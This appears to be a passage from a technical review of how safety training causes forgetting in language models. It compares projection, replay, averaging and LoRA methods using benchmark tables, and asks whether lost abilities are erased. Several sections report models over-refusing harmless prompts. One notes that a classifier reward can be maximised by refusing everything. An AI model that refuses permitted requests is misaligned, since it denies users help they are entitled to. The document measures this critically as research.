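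After each task, Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) records each layer's inputs on a sample of the task's data and finds the main directions among them. It then removes those directions from every later gradient. Suppose an old input to a layer is (1, 0) and a new one is (1, 1). An ordinary update of δ(1, 1) to the layer's weights changes its output by δ on the old input and by 2δ on the new one. GPM removes the (1, 0) component, which leaves an update of δ(0, 1). This update still changes the output on the new input by δ but doesn't change the output on the old one.

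Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with the older method, GPM, on Qwen with SFT. GPM raised IFEval from 57.3 to 61.9, nearly as high as OGPSA's 63.0, but left SimpleQA at 1.06. OGPSA had the higher average gain, 39.06% against 32.64%, but without SimpleQA, GPM's would have been higher. GPM refused more WildChat prompts, 61.6% against 57.6%. On the other eight tests, OGPSA matched or beat GPM, but never by more than about 1.5 points.

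Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning for safety. (This is a different team from the one behind the non-decoupling theorems.) Their method, NSPO, takes 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code, and collects each layer's inputs into a matrix K. It then allows only updates Δ for which ΔK is close to zero. If ΔK is exactly zero,

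(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

and the layer treats the reference inputs just as it did before. Unlike OGPSA's guarantee, this equation holds for an update of any size. It applies only to the reference inputs, though, and real inputs rarely leave any direction completely unused. NSPO therefore permits directions that the inputs use very little, with a cut-off of 0.0005 on the relevant eigenvalues. Niu and colleagues also prove that the projected gradient does not raise the safety loss for a small enough step, which is true of any orthogonal projection.

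NSPO cut the share of harmful responses on SORRY-Bench by more than half in both models tested, from 41.9% to 19.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 34.2% to 16.8% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Qwen's scores on general knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed level or rose slightly. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 96.2% to 93.2%, and its other six general scores each changed by less than a point. Niu and colleagues ran each test three times and reported standard deviations, so these results are more reliable than those for OGPSA.

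They also ran the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, without projection. It made the models safe but noticeably less capable when run without a KL penalty, and adding the penalty preserved ability but lost much of the safety. NSPO largely avoided both problems. This comparison matters more than the one with DPO, because the DPO baselines used a β of only 0.001, which barely holds a model near its reference.

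GRPO without a penalty did surprisingly large damage, given that Shenfeld and colleagues found almost no forgetting with a similar set-up. The reward may explain the difference. Niu and colleagues scored answers with a safety classifier, so a model could get the maximum reward by refusing everything, whereas a mathematics reward requires correct answers. None of their safety benchmarks measures refusals of harmless prompts, so part of NSPO's success, like OGPSA's, may come from preventing over-refusal.

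Protecting general ability more strongly leaves less room for safety training. As the reference set grew from 500 to 2,000 examples, general ability improved and safety declined. With a looser cut-off, safety improved and general ability declined. Choosing two directions in OGPSA or a threshold in NSPO therefore partly determines how much safety training is allowed.

### Later methods and their critics

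In *OrthAlign* (2025), Lin, Xu and colleagues used projection to train for several preferences in turn. After a first stage, such as harmlessness training, they decompose the weight change into directions ranked by strength. They restrict the next stage to the weak directions, and choose how many it can use by checking that the reward on the earlier data stays within a tolerance. They report an average improvement of 13.96% over the best competing method when training for three objectives.

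One of the theorems behind OrthAlign doesn't quite establish what it is meant to. Lin and colleagues define a safety score where higher is better, then prove an upper limit on how much an update can increase it, but protecting safety requires a limit on how much the score can fall. The argument works if one replaces the score with a loss, which is presumably what they intended.

The choice of directions also affects how much a model retains in ordinary fine-tuning. *Fora* (2026) compared directions taken from the geometry of the weights with directions taken from the model's behaviour on the ability to be kept. The behaviour-based directions preserved more in all three settings, although the gain was modest (1.79 points of GSM8K accuracy in one setting).

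However, safety may not have its own separate directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) examined five Llama and Qwen models and found that directions taken from safety updates amplified both useful and harmful behaviour. If so, a projection that protects general ability could also block some of what a model needs to learn about safety. Llama's WildChat score after OGPSA is consistent with this.

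*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses curvature to choose directions, permitting only updates along which a measure of lost ability is nearly flat. It proves that, for a single layer, this rule allows every update that an exact null-space rule like NSPO's allows, and may allow others. The null-space rule freezes the layer's output, which is stricter than necessary because that output can change without affecting the model's predictions. CrispEdit kept average losses of ability below 1%, but the task was correcting individual facts, a much smaller change than safety training.

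The optimizer can undermine any of these methods. Sun and colleagues write their update as plain gradient descent, but most language-model training uses Adam or a close variant, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients. This rescaling can turn a safe direction into a harmful one. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If Adam divides the second gradient's entries by 1 and 0.5, the step lies along (1, −2), which is no longer at right angles to (1, 1).

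In *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) identified a related problem with partial projection. If a method halves the gradient along a protected direction, Adam's running measure also shrinks, and dividing by it cancels much of the protection. They measured an effective learning rate in the protected directions 2.14 times what it would have been with an unmodified running measure, close to the factor of 2 their analysis predicts. OGPSA removes only two directions from a gradient with billions of entries, so this effect is probably small there, though the change of direction could still occur.

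Hu and colleagues measured the effect in a 256-million-parameter model that learned eight kinds of text in turn. With ordinary data, standard projection methods reduced forgetting from 12.6 to between 10.3 and 10.8 on the study's scale. With data chosen so that the old and new gradients overlapped heavily, they reduced it only from 13.2 to 12.5 at best. The researchers' fix, which computes Adam's running measure from the original gradient and weakens the projection when the overlap is high, reduced forgetting on the high-overlap data to 9.4. Replaying 0.5% of the old data also beat the standard projection methods, with scores of 9.8 on the ordinary data and 11.6 on the high-overlap data.

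## Replay, weight averaging and low-rank updates

Gradient projection is a fairly specialized remedy. Developers can also mix ordinary examples into safety training, average the trained weights with the old ones, or train only a small set of added weights. Sun and colleagues tried all three with the same 10,000 safety prompts they used to test projection.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of toxic WildChat messages that the model refused, then its IFEval score for following instructions. Before safety training, the two values were 16.0 and 64.3 for Qwen, and 15.8 and 67.3 for Llama.

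| Model and training | No remedy | General examples added | Weights averaged | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT | 64.2, 57.3 | 26.6, 53.4 | 45.6, 61.7 | 68.8, 51.4 |
| Qwen, DPO | 41.4, 63.2 | 21.0, 62.9 | 26.2, 62.5 | 42.8, 61.6 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 65.8, 51.9 | 35.2, 56.9 | 50.0, 60.4 | 69.9, 29.4 |
| Llama, SFT | 50.0, 57.1 | 14.4, 58.6 | 31.2, 64.0 | 42.6, 51.2 |
| Llama, DPO | 42.8, 41.2 | 15.4, 64.5 | 30.8, 63.4 | 43.8, 59.0 |
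| Llama, SFT then DPO | 59.4, 43.3 | 17.6, 59.2 | 36.0, 62.1 | 80.8, 16.8 |

### Mixing in general examples

For replay, Sun and colleagues added 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback. They used the highest-rated answer to each prompt as the SFT target and as the chosen answer in DPO, and the lowest-rated answer as the rejected answer in DPO.

Replay cancelled much of the safety training. All three Llama models ended up refusing about as many WildChat messages as before any safety training. More jailbreak resistance remained when training included SFT. After SFT and DPO, Llama scored 75.7 on StrongReject with replay and 99.9 without it, compared with 56.6 at the start. After DPO alone, Llama scored 57.3 with replay, almost the same as at the start.

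General examples made up half of the mixture but about 84% of the SFT tokens, because they are much longer. Adding them raised the number of input tokens from 4.0 million to 25.2 million. If the training software averaged the loss over tokens, as is common, the refusals contributed only a small part of each SFT gradient. Longer answers also tend to produce larger gradients in DPO, because its loss uses the log-probability of the whole answer. A smaller share of general examples might have preserved more of the model's safety.

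Replay did not reliably protect ability either. On Qwen with SFT, SimpleQA recovered fully, from 0.8 to 3.5, but IFEval fell from 57.3 to 53.4 and GPQA from 34.2 to 23.6. A likely reason is that UltraFeedback replaced Qwen's original training data, which Qwen's developers have not released. Other models wrote the UltraFeedback answers, so SFT on them shifted the distribution further. Ouyang and colleagues mixed real pre-training text into InstructGPT's training, and their replay worked much better. The Qwen result is therefore a poor test of whether replaying the original data would have prevented the damage.

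Replay was also the slowest method that Sun and colleagues timed. SFT with the general examples took 4 hours 5 minutes, over an hour longer than SFT with projection and more than twice as long as plain SFT.

### Averaging with the starting model

Weight averaging needs no extra data. After safety training, the developer replaces each weight with an average of its values before and after training. If the two values count equally, this halves the change that training made to each weight.

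Under the Taylor expansion, moving half as far should roughly halve first-order effects and cut second-order effects to about a quarter. After SFT and DPO, the averaged models kept 56% of the StrongReject gain on Qwen and 62% on Llama, but only 31% of the IFEval drop on Qwen and 22% on Llama. These results are roughly what we would expect if refusals grew in proportion to the distance moved and the damage to instruction following came mostly from second-order effects. The match may be a coincidence, however, because test scores are not values of the loss function and Sun and colleagues do not specify equal weighting.

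On SimpleQA, by contrast, 61% of Qwen's loss and 53% of Llama's remained after averaging, so these losses shrank at about the same rate as the safety gains. This would make sense if the models were getting factual questions wrong mainly because they refused to answer them.

Even with averaging, Qwen's StrongReject score dropped from 95.5 to 73.4, a large loss of safety. As with projection, gentler training might have worked just as well.

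### Low-rank updates

LoRA's small added matrices change each original weight matrix W by

ΔW = BA

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 16 means training 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Fewer trainable directions could mean less interference with old abilities.

After SFT and DPO, LoRA gave the worst ability scores of any method, with IFEval at 29.4 on Qwen and 16.8 on Llama. But Sun and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times higher for LoRA (0.0001) than for full training (0.000001). A low rank limits the number of directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not how far it can change in each. The result therefore doesn't show that low-rank updates cause more forgetting than full updates of comparable strength.

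Even at that learning rate, LoRA did better than full training when DPO was used alone, leaving Llama's IFEval score at 59.0, while full training lowered it to 41.2. The worst damage occurred only when LoRA DPO followed LoRA SFT. The squeezing effect may have contributed, though nobody measured it.

After both LoRA stages, Llama scored 10.3% on GPQA. The questions have four options, so a model that had merely lost its knowledge of science should still have scored about 25% by guessing. Llama was probably refusing to answer or failing to give its answer in a usable form. It also scored 61.2% on MMLU, so much of its knowledge was still available.

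### Replaying safety examples during later training

Replay can also protect safety training from the effects of later training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) separates two ways it might do this. Replay might teach the model a set of supplied answers, or it might keep the model's outputs close to those of the original model.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on three tasks in turn: completing Python code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. The replay set had another 500, made up of 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers. The total loss was

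L = L_task + β · L_answers + α · L_scores

Here L_answers is the SFT loss on the supplied answers. L_scores is the mean squared difference between the trained model's output scores and the original model's output scores for the same text. (Output scores are the raw numbers a model converts into token probabilities.) Setting each of α and β to zero or one gives four versions of training.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured harmful compliance on 240 requests from HarmBench, and over-refusal on 500 difficult harmless prompts from OR-Bench and 250 easier ones from XSTest. Each cell below gives the percentages for harmful compliance, over-refusal on OR-Bench and over-refusal on XSTest. The trained models' scores are averages over three task orders.

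| Training | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1, 13.0, 4.8 | 5.8, 72.4, 4.8 |
| Tasks only | 69.6, 3.9, 2.8 | 38.3, 11.1, 3.5 |
| Tasks and supplied answers | 1.0, 66.4, 28.0 | 1.2, 77.2, 24.9 |
| Tasks and score matching | 46.7, 18.1, 7.9 | 4.9, 74.9, 4.5 |
| Tasks and both | 7.1, 60.5, 17.3 | 1.4, 72.3, 10.5 |

Compared with the original Mistral, supplied answers lowered harmful compliance by 51.1 points but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench by 53.4 points. Score matching changed these rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. The value of staying close to the original model depends on how that model behaved. Mistral complied with about half of the harmful requests before any of this training, and score matching preserved most of that behaviour. Llama began with little harmful compliance but heavy over-refusal, and score matching preserved both.

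Training on supplied answers seems to have made Mistral more willing to refuse without helping it recognize difficult harmless prompts. The share of harmful requests it did not comply with, minus its over-refusal rate on OR-Bench, was 34.9 points before this training and 32.6 after. With XSTest in place of OR-Bench, the difference grew from 43.1 to 71.0 points, so the model got better at separating harmful requests from easier harmless ones.

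The combined effect of the two signals was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. On Mistral, supplied answers cut harmful compliance by 68.6 points when added to task training alone, but by 39.6 points when score matching was already in use. Part of this difference is unavoidable because a model that already complies less has less room to improve. Using both signals led to less over-refusal than supplied answers alone, but slightly more harmful compliance on Mistral.

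The balance of harmful and harmless prompts in the replay set also mattered. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested the combined version with equal numbers of each, in two task orders on Mistral. Over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in the first order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the second, while harmful compliance rose from 8.3% to 13.8% in the first and from 6.7% to 7.9% in the second.

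None of this hurt performance on the new tasks much. Mistral's code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 in every version. Learning these tasks therefore did not require eroding safety, since 500 examples among 5,500 could prevent the erosion. The conflict that, in theory, makes sequential training worse than joint training seems to have been mild here. However, all the later training was LoRA fine-tuning on target answers, so the results may not carry over to DPO.

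### The effect of task order

Without replay, all six possible task orders increased harmful compliance. On average, it rose by 16.6 points on Mistral, to 68.7%, and by 27.7 points on Llama, to 33.5%. The final task made a large difference:

| Final task | Mistral, harmful compliance | Llama, harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 75.4% | 47.7% |
| German summaries | 68.2% | 30.9% |
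| Python code | 62.5% | 22.1% |

Training on science questions raised Llama's harmful compliance only to 10.4% when it came first, much less than when it came later. Code training lowered harmful compliance in all four runs where it came last, for instance from 72.9% to 57.9% in one Mistral run. A developer who tested each task separately could therefore misjudge the risk of the whole sequence. With both replay signals, harmful compliance stayed low in every order, averaging 7.4% on Mistral and 1.1% on Llama.

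Three rounds of training on code alone raised harmful compliance by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama, so the damage did not require varied tasks.

### The refusal direction as a measure of safety

Researchers sometimes track a model's safety through its refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If later training rotates this direction, one might expect refusals to weaken.

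Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the cosine between the original direction and the final one is a poor guide to harmful compliance. On Mistral, the cosine was 0.737 after task training alone and 0.718 with supplied answers, but the model complied with 69.6% of harmful requests in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Score matching kept the cosine at 0.976, yet the model still complied with 46.7% of harmful requests.

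Refusals could also stop depending on the refusal direction. When the researchers suppressed each Llama model's own refusal direction, refusals fell by 71% after score matching but only 6% after training on supplied answers. The remaining refusals may depend on other directions or layers, since the test used one layer and 60 prompts. A method that protects an internal direction therefore also needs a behavioural test.

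The behavioural scores are also limited because automated classifiers produced all of them and nobody checked the classifiers' error rates. A smaller test on Gemma-2-9B, with one task order, showed the same contrast. Training with supplied answers gave 1.2% harmful compliance and 91.6% over-refusal on OR-Bench, compared with 2.1% and 82.4% for score matching.

### Leaving out the most damaging examples

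A developer without safety data to replay might instead remove the ordinary examples that do the most harm. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding them by the length of each example's gradient.

In an initial test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of harmless instructions and answers. Training on the examples with the longest gradients raised Qwen's harmful compliance from 2.1% to 18.4%. Random examples raised it to 12.7%, and those near the median gradient length to 5.8%. Llama showed the same pattern.

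Within each training batch, their full method drops examples whose loss is unusually high or low, measures the gradients of the rest, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median length. Bach and colleagues applied it while training three models on general instructions, then mathematics, then medical questions, then reading comprehension. The table gives harmful compliance averaged over the four stages.

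| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Near-median gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. O-LoRA trains a low-rank update for each task and keeps it orthogonal to the earlier ones. Its good results suggest that low-rank training can reduce forgetting when the method also constrains the direction of the updates.

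The KL penalty was meant to keep the model close to the original, but it hardly helped. Since these methods use no safety examples, the penalty presumably applied to the new tasks' prompts. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's score matching imposed a similar constraint on safety prompts and prevented most of the erosion, so the choice of prompts may matter more than the strictness of the constraint.

Large updates alone do not explain the damage. Clipping the gradients, which shortens them without changing their direction, reduced harmful compliance on Qwen2.5 only to 31.2%. Bach and colleagues suggest that high-gradient examples pull the model back towards its pre-trained state. In the Dolly experiment, the outputs of models trained on such examples ended slightly closer to the pre-trained model's and further from the aligned model's.

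Answer length may be a simpler explanation. High-gradient examples had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group and 201.7 for the low-gradient group. Many of the high-gradient examples were classification tasks or questions with a short answer in a given text, which conflict with the aligned model's tendency to produce long answers. Averaging over more tokens also tends to cancel noise, which reduces the gradient's norm. Selecting by answer length might therefore give much of the benefit without the 51% extra computation that the gradients require.

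Low-gradient examples preserved safety even better than those near the median, with harmful compliance of 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0% on the three models, but scores on the new tasks were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower. These comparisons do not include refusals of harmless requests, so a model could score well on safety by over-refusing as much as before or more.

### Six preference stages in a row

These experiments on later training used target answers. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied preference training on six datasets in turn, covering instruction following, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. It compared its method with older ones that used both SFT and DPO.

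LifeAlign combines replay with two other changes. For replay, it adds a fifth of each task's data to a limited store after training on that task, then mixes the store into the next task's data. One of the other changes is to multiply the DPO loss by (1 − σ(h))², where h is the scaled difference between the two log-ratios. This sharply reduces training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. At σ(h) = 0.9, for example, the weight on a pair's gradient falls from 0.1 in ordinary DPO to about 0.003. The reduction applies to pairs learned in earlier tasks only if the reference model stays fixed, because a new reference would reset h to zero.

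The other change, consolidation, edits the weights after each task. It removes the weakest parts of the new LoRA update, then halves the part that overlaps with earlier updates. If an earlier update was (1, 0) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8), the new update becomes (0.3, 0.8). This resembles gradient projection but acts once, on the finished update.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with DeepSeek's model judging the answers. The final score is the average over all six tasks at the end of training.

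| Method | Final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| Replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| Replay and weighted loss | 51.8 | −4.5 |
| Replay and consolidation | 55.6 | 0.0 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| Joint training | 57.0 | n/a |

Replay closed a little over half of the gap between sequential and joint training. Consolidation contributed more than the weighted loss, which suggests that much of the remaining gap came from overlapping weight changes. But LifeAlign's advantage over replay varied by model, from 8.3 points on Qwen to 3.5 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and only 0.7 on Mistral-7B.

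O-LoRA had a backward transfer of −18.3 in Li and colleagues' experiments, although it did well in Bach and colleagues' experiments. Keeping updates orthogonal therefore did not protect these preferences. The judge's average mixes safety with several other qualities, so Li and colleagues do not establish whether the final model would refuse harmful requests more reliably.

### Whether lost abilities are erased

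A remedy that prevents a drop in a score does not show whether the model would have lost the ability or only stopped using it. Retraining a model whose score has dropped can help distinguish these cases, provided the retraining data do not contain the test answers.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), using invented biographies so they could control exactly what the model knew. They pre-trained a model on facts such as the birthdays and employers of 100,000 fictional people, then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

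The researchers then retrained the model for one epoch on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they did this after those first 150 steps, and to 96% when they waited until the end of training. The retraining data contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts in its weights. It had mostly lost the ability to produce them when asked.

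Replay during training worked well in this setting too. Final accuracy on the old questions rose from 11.2% with no remedy to 76.9% when the researchers kept 20% of the old data, and to 80.6% when they kept half. Freezing the model's lower layers reached 44.2% without any old data. EWC and gradient projection reached only about 13%. The projection method removed an average of the harmful directions from ten trial runs, but those directions varied too much between runs for the average to be useful.

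Zheng and colleagues also tested whether lost safety could be restored. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples, which reduced its safety score on harmful requests from 100% to zero. They then trained it for ten epochs on ten other harmful requests, paired with refusals that the original model had written. The score rose to about 99%.

This is weaker evidence than the biographies. A few refusals might have reactivated the old safety training, but they might also have taught the model to refuse almost everything, as happened when Zbib and colleagues trained models on refusals alone. The safety score counts only harmful requests, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. One could tell them apart by also testing harmless requests and giving the same ten examples to a model that had no safety training.

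In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, training on code lowered harmful compliance after other tasks had raised it, without using any safety examples. Some of the earlier safety behaviour may have come back, or the model might have given less usable answers to harmful requests because it had just trained on code.

Some forgetting does seem to involve real loss. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues gave Llama-2 base models ten epochs of SFT on general instructions. They took a copy after each epoch and briefly trained it on ordinary web text, chosen to resemble the pre-training data and teach little new. Early in SFT, this extra training restored scores on MMLU and ARC, a set of science questions, to about their original level or slightly above. It no longer did after about four epochs of SFT for the 7-billion-parameter model and two for the 13-billion-parameter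 model.

The timing may not apply to safety training, which often uses different data and lower learning rates, and the scores changed by only a few points. But the result is evidence against treating all forgetting as a problem of access. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models memorized more of the SFT data as training went on, and suggest this may have displaced older knowledge.

Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues ran a recovery test on a model trained with SFT and then DPO. Sun and colleagues and Li and colleagues trained with both methods but do not report a recovery test. A researcher could start with Sun and colleagues' Llama model, whose IFEval score fell sharply after both stages. They could briefly train it on instructions unrelated to IFEval and give the original model the same training as a control. If the damaged model quickly caught up, it had probably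 kept the ability to follow instructions. The researcher would also need to measure refusals again, because the same training could restore instruction following by undoing the safety training.

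## Forgetting in released models and in developers' own pipelines

Researchers made most of the damaged models in these experiments themselves, often by training on a few thousand examples of one kind. Developers use far more data and can discard a run that goes wrong. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) measured how much forgetting remains in released models by comparing nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after a stage of training, on about 100 sub-benchmarks.

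### Counting the answers that change

A benchmark score can stay level while many answers change. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, then loses 15 of those answers and gains 15 others, it still scores 70%. Harmon and colleagues count losses and gains separately because facts are not interchangeable. Learning the name of one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They define forgetting as the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and the gain as the share that go from wrong to right. They call the gain backward transfer, a term that usually means the net change.

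Most of the tests are multiple-choice, so some right answers are lucky guesses. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among k options. The share of questions that should go from right to wrong by chance is then

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

where a_before and a_after are the accuracies before and after training. The first factor estimates how many questions the model got right by luck, and the second is its error rate afterwards.

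Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%. Wrong guesses should outnumber lucky ones by three to one, so 20% wrong answers imply about 6.7% lucky ones. Multiplying that by the later error rate of 30% gives about 2%, the share of answers expected to change from right to wrong by chance. If 10% of answers changed from right to wrong, subtracting this 2% leaves 8%. Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for this example, which does not follow from their formula.

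The correction may also be too small. It assumes that the trained model misses questions first answered by a lucky guess no more often than any others. If the model still doesn't know those answers and guesses again, it will miss three-quarters of them, which comes to 5 points instead of 2. In practice, the leftover noise seems modest, at least for strong models. Reasoning training seems to have barely changed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, which lost 1.3% of answers and gained 1.4%. A second measure, which counts a change only when repeated runs agree, showed the same trends.

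### Losses and gains after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning turns a base model into an assistant. For Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the comparison covers everything the developers did between the base model and the assistant, including SFT and DPO, so it can't separate their effects. Each cell gives the corrected percentage of answers lost, then the percentage gained.

| Category | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
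|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 11.7, 7.9 | 16.5, 5.2 | 14.0, 5.3 | 15.2, 3.0 | 25.3, 3.9 |
| Knowledge | 6.8, 13.3 | 15.0, 7.5 | 23.4, 5.1 | 15.3, 7.7 | 20.6, 10.8 |
| Mathematics, multiple-choice | 7.7, 18.9 | 4.2, 19.0 | 6.2, 17.8 | 4.5, 15.9 | 7.3, 19.3 |
| All categories | 8.5, 10.5 | 8.2, 11.0 | 8.0, 8.9 | 6.7, 8.2 | 10.8, 11.4 |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is under 10% and moderate from 10% to 20%. Overall forgetting is low for Qwen and just moderate for Llama. The worst losses are mostly in culture and knowledge, while mathematics improved in every model. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B rose by about three points, but nearly a fifth of its answers changed.

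Larger models forgot less. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen lost about a sixth of its earlier correct answers (8.5 of 50.2 percentage points), and the 32-billion-parameter one lost less than a tenth (6.7 of 72.3 points). Forgetting fell more steeply with size in the coding versions of Qwen2.5, from 13.0% in the smallest to 8.4% in the largest.

The category names are misleading, though. "Culture" has only two tasks, one about sport and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories, so a model that got worse at counting would appear to have lost knowledge.

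The prompts also differed. Base models saw worked examples that showed the answer format, while assistants got only instructions. When the researchers gave instruction-only prompts to base models specialized for code and mathematics, forgetting looked much larger, mainly because the models answered in the wrong format. On MMLU, the base models had to answer directly while the assistants could reason first, which probably accounts for some of the gain in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues attribute the gains largely to better use of what the model already knew.

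### Narrow and mixed training data

The study also covers models that developers trained further on worked reasoning. Two of them started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and were trained on large datasets. OpenThinker3, trained on a mixture of subjects, lost 8.4% of answers and gained 9.7%. NVIDIA's OpenCodeReasoning model, trained only on code, lost 17.7% and gained 6.7%. Other models also forgot less after training on mixed data.

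Some of the code model's losses are formatting errors. It sometimes replied with a number when the question asked for the letter of an option. Harmon and colleagues used another model to extract such answers, which corrected the worst cases but did not change the overall trends.

A comparison of released models found no systematic difference in forgetting between SFT and reinforcement learning, whereas controlled experiments usually found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. The released models also differ in size, starting point and data, any of which could mask the effect of the training method.

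These reasoning comparisons include a safety category, which the instruction-tuning ones omit. The code model lost 28% of the safety answers it had known, the same proportion as across all categories. But the safety questions are multiple-choice and cover subjects such as ethics, law and common misconceptions, so a model could answer them all correctly and still comply with a harmful request.

### When averaging fails

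Sun and colleagues had some success with averaging the weights of a safety-trained model and its starting point. Harmon and colleagues tried this on released models and found that it did not reliably help. The outcome seemed to depend on how far training had moved the weights, measured as the length of the change divided by the length of the starting weights.

For OpenThinker-7B, an earlier model in the OpenThinker series, that ratio was only 1.8%. A mixture with four-fifths of the weight on the starting model scored 67.3% on MMLU after correction for guessing, slightly above the starting model's 66.1% and well above OpenThinker-7B's 60.0%. For OpenThinker3, the ratio was about 20%. OpenThinker3 and its starting model each scored roughly two-thirds, but averages of the two scored 25% and 32% and often repeated words or phrases without ever giving an answer.

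The third case, Qwen2.5-Coder, had a ratio of 87%, and averaging it with the base model also did damage. Safety training at a low learning rate probably moves the weights much less than that, so these failures don't contradict Sun and colleagues' results. They suggest that a developer should check how far the weights have moved before averaging.

### Why released models seem to forget less

Harmon and colleagues conclude that common training pipelines cause far less forgetting than the continual-learning literature suggests. They exaggerate the contrast a little by classing an earlier study's 10% drop on MMLU as high forgetting, although their own scale would put a 10% loss on the border between low and moderate. Still, the average scores of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 rose overall, while many laboratory studies report clear declines.

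The training data are one likely reason. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. SFT for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 2.27 million examples, and only 4% of the prompts came from safety datasets. DPO used 200,000 examples, of which 6% were for safety. Every target in Sun and colleagues' data was a refusal. In a mixture like Olmo's, ordinary answers outnumber refusals by more than fifteen to one, so the model is much less likely to learn to refuse requests in general.

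Selection also affects how much forgetting appears in released models. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, then chose checkpoints by their benchmark scores and some informal questioning. Their final SFT reasoning model is an average of two such checkpoints. Laboratory experiments usually report a single run, even if it is one that a developer would have discarded.

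Choosing the checkpoint with the best average score can still lose individual correct answers. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) examined reinforcement learning for agents, which act over many steps with tools. In all five domains tested, earlier checkpoints solved many tasks that the selected checkpoint could not. Training one model on the strengths of those earlier checkpoints recovered only some of the losses, and performance on a few tasks got worse.

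Finally, the two bodies of research often measure different things. Harmon and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the scores of Sun and colleagues' models fell much less on such tests than on IFEval. A survey that tested released models on instruction following and refusals might find considerably more forgetting.

### Olmo 3 after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

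Ettinger and colleagues published scores for Olmo 3 after every stage, and the table shows those for the reasoning models. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and PopQA tests recall of facts. The last column gives scores after the developers extended reinforcement learning (RL) from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Test | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: RL | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: RL | 32B: longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
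| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

The developers fairly summarize the three stages as bringing consistent gains, but not every test improved. DPO lowered IFEval scores by 2.0 points in the smaller model and 3.3 in the larger one. DPO also lowered scores on IFBench, another test of following precise instructions. The standard deviation of IFEval scores between repeated runs was about 0.9 points, so the drops are probably real. They are smaller than those Sun and colleagues found when they added DPO after SFT.

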